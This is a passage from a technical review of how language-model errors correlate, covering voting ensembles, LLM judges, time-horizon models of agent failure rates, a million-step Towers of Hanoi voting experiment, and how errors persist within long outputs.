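error with unlimited models = Φ(t/√λ)

This is above zero whenever λ is. If λ is zero, the models err independently and the error of the vote goes to zero.

| Correlation λ | Error floor, models with 95% accuracy | Error floor, models with 99% accuracy |
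|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.78 | 3.1% | 0.42% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 0.71% |

The value 0.78 is Chen's estimate for 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. At that level, a vote over any number of models with 95% accuracy would remove less than 40% of their errors.

The individual term ξ_j includes both random slips and mistakes that model j makes every time but other models don't. A vote among different models can remove both, but a vote over repeated answers from one model can remove only the slips. This is the main reason to use a second model rather than sample the first one again, provided the second is about as accurate.

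The formula assumes that all models have the same accuracy and that all pairs have the same correlation. It also seems to understate how often every model fails at once. With Chen's estimate of λ, it predicts that all 67 models should miss the same 2.1% of the problems, but they all missed 17 of 330, or 5.2%. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above both predictions.

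Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't settle this. If three models each fail half of a test, and every pair fails a quarter of the questions together, all three might fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen attributes the excess on MATH-500 to a common cause that makes every model fail at once. Roughly ten problems with a faulty answer key, or with answers that the grading program misreads, would be enough to create that excess. Misread answers are a realistic possibility, because Chen had to regrade all the answers after finding that an earlier program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

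A vote across models is often no more accurate than the best single model. In Donghwan Kim's audit, a vote among three models was more accurate than the best of the three in only about 10% of groups, although in every group at least one model correctly answered some questions that the best one missed. The vote among the 15 models on Colombian law scored 84.3%, compared with Gemini's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models get the same questions wrong.

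That conclusion mixes the effect of correlated errors with the effect of including weaker models. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, so the vote improved on the average by almost ten points and beat 11 of them. It was less accurate than Gemini partly because it gave the same weight to much weaker models. Correlation still made the vote much less accurate, since a vote among 15 independent models with these accuracies would be wrong on at most about 2% of questions instead of 15.7%.

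Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and say that the models collectively know the answers. But at least one of 15 models guessing evenly and independently would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure is no evidence of such knowledge, and it greatly overstates what a better method of choosing between models could recover. Chen tried four methods of predicting which model would be right on each question, and the best achieved about 9% of the possible gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

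### A second model as the checker

Shared errors also make a model less reliable at checking another model's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against the answers of one model, the judge, instead of the answer key. They found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. The overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

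Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The correlation between similarity and marks, controlling for accuracy, was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A checker that resembles the model it checks will therefore tend to miss the same errors that repeated sampling fails to remove.

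### Why models share errors

Shared training is the most obvious explanation for why models agree on wrong answers, but having the same developer explains only a little of that agreement. In the regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Chen similarly found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from one developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. These differences are small compared with the total agreement.

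Different developers may still train on much of the same text, and none of these studies measures that overlap. Public records also don't show every connection between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for gaps in knowledge more directly. If several questions depend on the same fact, models should tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Across 24 models, the largest such pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Little remained when Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every rotation. Ali also found that questions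 can seem related because one run uses the same random seed or worked examples for all of them, so an experimenter can create correlated errors by accident.

There is better direct evidence that some wrong options attract more errors than others. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to and with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the question, the model still strongly preferred certain options. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, the wrong options that most closely resembled the right answer accounted for 34% of the errors in Arabic, compared with 27% for randomly chosen ones. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, the errors were spread almost evenly among the wrong options.

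Controlling for tempting wrong options requires a chance level of agreement for each question, which *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides. Each model answered the GPQA Diamond questions in five separate runs. For each pair, the expected agreement is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, multiplied by how often the other models' wrong answers match on that question. A wrong option that attracts all the models raises both expected and observed agreement, so the method isolates agreement specific to the pair. By design, however, it also removes any blind spot that all the models share.

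When Chen asked the GPQA Diamond questions in free-response form, all the models failed on the same 12.7%, a larger share than with multiple choice. Shared failure therefore doesn't depend on tempting answer options. Part of the increase is probably because lucky guesses are rarer without options. When dozens of models answer a multiple-choice question, at least one is likely to guess correctly.

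*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also avoids answer options by studying forecasts of future events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose outcomes the models might already have known. The correlation alone can't show that the models share a blind spot. Even forecasters who knew the exact probability of every event would have perfectly correlated errors, because surprising outcomes would make all of them wrong in the same direction.

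Difficulty can explain why models fail on the same questions but not why they choose the same wrong answer. If a question is so hard that every model guesses, their wrong answers will match only at the rate expected by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues largely avoid this explanation by looking only at questions that both models failed. Li and colleagues partly control for difficulty by shuffling failures only among similar states, but some states within a group may still be much harder than others.

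If an answer key is wrong, good models should agree almost completely on the answer it marks as an error, as they did in six of Bradley's seven cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues relied on the official keys of their two leaderboards, so some of the agreement they found may come from correct answers marked as wrong. In *ADAGE*, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points when the researchers left out questions flagged for possible faults, so those questions can't explain most of the errors there.

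Li and colleagues checked their labels in more detail. Excluding 98 records with conflicting labels or duplicated inputs changed no system's score in any group by more than 3.5 points. In the three simulators, where they could calculate the consequences of each action, between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" choices were as good as the official answer. These checks cover the whole benchmark and don't single out the 141 shared failures, so it remains unclear how many of those are real mistakes. Replaying the systems' choices would show which of the shared failures from the simulators are real.

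## Errors in long tasks

If every step of a task has to succeed and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance falls to one half after about 690 steps. Errors in long tasks are also connected in a way that errors on separate test questions are not, because a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

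### A constant failure rate

METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each agent's results and reports a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls with length. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so

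S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, and h is the 50% time horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. The length an agent completes 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length it completes 50% of the time. For a 99% success rate, the task must be about 70 times shorter than h.

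METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The constant-rate model then predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. The constant-rate model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less closely. On METR's original suite of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes under the model, but METR's estimate was only 27 minutes.

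In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. He relied on an analysis by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ = 1 and falls over time if κ is less than 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The model values would put the 80% horizon at 15% to 28% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 9% of the 50% horizon.

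### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A gap like the one for Opus 4.5 can also arise if the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose that 60% of tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and the other 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's 50% horizon is then about 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon about 28 minutes, almost the same as METR's figures. As tasks get longer, the success rate falls quickly at first because the agent soon fails most of the hard ones. After that, nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, so the overall failure rate appears to decline. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

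Rerunning failed tasks helps less if tasks differ in this way. At the 50% horizon in this example, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks and about 17% of the easy ones, so a rerun would fix only about one in six failures. If all tasks of that length were equally hard, a rerun would fix half.

Zhao proves that METR's curves can't settle which explanation is right. METR uses the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

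which makes the 80% horizon equal to 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. Whenever β is 1 or less, so that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a suitable mix of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. So does a mix of tasks whose failure rates rise over time. In METR's newer data, nine of the ten leading models that Zhao analysed have an estimated β of no more than 1. In the older data, the estimates for o3 and GPT-5 were 1.07 and 1.11. Those values give ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, fairly close to the 0.32 that a constant rate predicts.

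The 80% figures also depend on how METR fits its curves, because it reads both horizons off the same fitted curve instead of measuring each one separately. Even if the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, fitting a curve of METR's form could give a ratio as low as 0.25 when most of the tasks are short. This could explain the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not the one for Opus 4.5.

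Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 newer tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. METR's curve instead assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If an agent completes about 80% of the tasks throughout the 2-to-30-minute range, a small change in its results could move its 80% horizon by many minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is within that range.

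The human times are also uncertain, since METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. Zhao also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon changed about tenfold when tasks of the same length were allowed to differ in difficulty. So the gap for Opus 4.5 is evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but its size is too uncertain to show much more.

### Running the same task twice

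Repeated runs can reveal what a curve of success rates hides. If the failure rate within each task is constant, doubling a task's length squares its success rate, and squaring the success rate also gives the chance that two independent runs both succeed. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it survives averaging over them:

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2t succeeds

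Zhao uses this relation as a test by finding the task length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs both succeed on the same task of length t. A length above 2t suggests that the failure rate falls during a task, and a length below 2t suggests that it rises. If every task were either always solved or never solved, the length would be t.

For the leading models, Zhao's median estimates correspond to lengths of about 1.3t in METR's older data and 1.4t in the newer data. Separate runs therefore agreed considerably more than constant failure rates would predict, even after accounting for differences in task difficulty. An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also found more agreement than constant failure rates would predict. The ordinary 50% horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding, whereas constant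 failure rates would make it four times that length.

One explanation is that the failure rate rises within a task, for instance because mistakes accumulate. Another is that a task's difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time people need for it. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the same task at several lengths.

The statistical evidence is also limited. In the older data, the 95% intervals for all five leading models excluded a constant or falling failure rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. But when Zhao kept only the newer tasks with measured human working times, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant or falling rate. The test assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. At most, the data cast doubt on a falling failure rate, and they do not show that the rate rises.

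### A million steps without an error

If errors at each step are mostly random, a system can remove them before they affect later steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments that asked a single model for the whole list of moves, success fell to zero beyond about six disks.

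Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and made a fresh call for every move. Each call received only the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call.

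Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers to a step are the same. With a required lead of k votes,

chance of choosing correctly at one step = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The model made an error in about one in 1,000 short answers. At that rate, a perfect solution to the puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, would be practically impossible without voting. If each vote is correct with probability 0.999 and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of at least one wrong decision in the whole puzzle falls to about 0.1%. The full system, with voting, made every move correctly.

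This depended on errors not recurring at the same steps. In a preliminary check, the researchers ran the model twice on the same random sample of 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. At one error per 1,000 steps, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check shows that most errors were random but can't rule out that as many as a quarter recur.

The full experiment included some exceptions, such as one step that needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The model received each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last, but in the wrong answers it read the first disk on one peg as the top one. It then placed disk 13 on that peg, although disk 2 was on top. The two competing wrong answers contained the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as separate candidates. If all the wrong answers had matched, their votes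 would have been counted together against the correct answer.

A single step where a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one can make the whole task fail. If the correct answer to one step had a probability of 0.4 and a wrong answer had 0.6, the vote would choose correctly at that step only about 23% of the time, however reliable the other million steps were. Majority voting therefore requires the correct answer to be the most likely one at every step.

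To reduce repeated errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked the model again. Longer answers were wrong about 10% of the time. When the researchers instead kept these answers and repaired the formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than they would have been if their errors were independent.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, the current position contained everything needed for the next move, and the system could compare answers by checking for exact matches. In programming, there is usually more than one correct way to write the next step, and finding the right steps is often the hard part. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide multiplication problems into steps themselves, and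 voting again raised accuracy, but these problems are still very different from most of METR's tasks.

### How a slip becomes persistent

Each call in the Towers of Hanoi experiment started without a record of earlier calls' reasoning. Normally, a model has its previous output in its context, including any mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models an explicit plan to carry out, so that failures would not come from poor planning. Models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors, although the reasoning models in the study did not show this effect.

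*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar pattern in long factual answers. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported than when it was supported. It was 1.08 times as likely for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely for the model with 8 billion parameters. For the larger model, the chance of an unsupported claim was about 29% after a supported one, and therefore about 50% after an unsupported one.

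The subject matter could explain part of this effect, because neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail. Chakrabarti partly controls for difficulty by looking only at answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, but difficulty can still vary within an answer.

Chakrabarti also intervened as the weaker model wrote, using a stronger model's probabilities to make it less likely to choose tokens on which the two disagreed by an unusual amount, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%, though these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best setting for each model. The result suggests that particular word choices lead to later errors, but the method requires a stronger model.

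The paper's title overstates its findings. On one set of questions, the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer was 63% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11% for the largest. By the end of the answer, the rate had risen by 14% of its starting value for the smallest model and by 153% for the largest, which implies final rates of about 72% and 28%. The largest model was therefore still much more reliable at the end.

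Chakrabarti reports that variance takes a growing share of error with scale, using a different meaning of variance. For each token a model might write next, let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the stronger model's. Then

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the two models disagree over the possible next tokens. Its share of the total rose from 31% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% for the one with 14 billion.

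A model that gave the same answer every time could show the same rise, so the rise does not mean that the larger models' answers differed more between runs. Some of the rise may also follow from the formula. When two probability distributions are close, the average of δ is roughly half its variance, so the squared average shrinks much faster than the variance as a model approaches the stronger one. The variance's share can therefore rise even while both terms shrink, as they did here.

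Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges some items into a target order. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. With a constant failure rate per move, 78% at 10 moves would mean 0.78³, or about 47%, at 30. Guo and colleagues propose that the chance of an error at each step instead grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken:

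ε(d) = ε₀ + cd

Their estimate of c for GPT-4o is 0.001. If we choose ε₀ to match the result at 10 moves, the chance of an error rises from about 2% at the start to 5% at step 30, and the predicted success rate at 30 moves is 35%, very close to the measured rate. This match is not strong evidence about the cause, because puzzles that need more moves also require a harder search.

The same general type of failure recurred across models. As they reasoned, the positions they wrote down drifted away from the true ones, and an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. All twelve models fell below 50% accuracy between 19 and 31 moves. Training on solutions of ideal length raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, but letting the models use software tools raised it from 17–42% to 76–94%. A model can therefore have a systematic tendency to lose track of positions even if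 it makes its first mistake in a different place in each run.

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, by contrast, the error rate per step barely changed as the number of disks grew. The tasks and models differ, but this is what we would expect if accumulated text, rather than the total length of the task, makes errors more frequent.

### A few decisive choices

A slip matters most when later work depends on it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a small share of the tokens in a text carry much of this risk, such as a factual claim or a logical operator. They replace the single error rate with two:

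P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here, k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower rate, e_non. If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are practically error-free, the text is correct 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, the text would almost never be correct.

Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other research and did not fit it to data. They assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. But one of their main sources found that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stayed fixed, a text ten times longer would have ten times as many key tokens, and accuracy would still fall exponentially, though more slowly.

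Some research suggests that reasoning slips at key tokens vary between samples, whereas gaps in knowledge produce the same error every time. After a slip, the rest of the text can be fluent and consistent with the wrong choice.

Suppose a programming agent has to infer early in a task whether the dates in a file put the day or the month first, and it infers correctly in 80% of runs. Its later work depends on that choice, so in a failed run it sorts, filters and summarises the records in a consistently wrong way. Someone who reads only that run might conclude that the agent always misreads the dates, although it reads them correctly in most runs.

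If the evaluator instead restarts the agent from the middle of the failed run, it will probably fail again, because the wrong date format is already in its context. The error is random across fresh runs but systematic across continuations of the same run. Voting on later steps would not help, but voting on the date format before the agent uses it would.

Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is how much several sampled answers differ in meaning and is used to flag claims the model is unsure of. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a sequence. The later errors were therefore harder to detect with this measure, and there were almost four times as many of them as first errors.

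A single run can therefore be internally consistent while separate runs differ, which may help explain why variance makes up more of the error when models reason for longer. But separate runs can also agree. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length, the figure would be about 60%.

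The 83% includes tasks that an agent always completes and tasks far beyond a weak agent's ability, so it is not the share of failures that recur. Two failed runs also count as agreeing even if they went wrong in different places. To find out how often an early mistake decides the result, researchers would need to locate the first serious mistake in each failed run, then restart the agent many times from just before and just after it.
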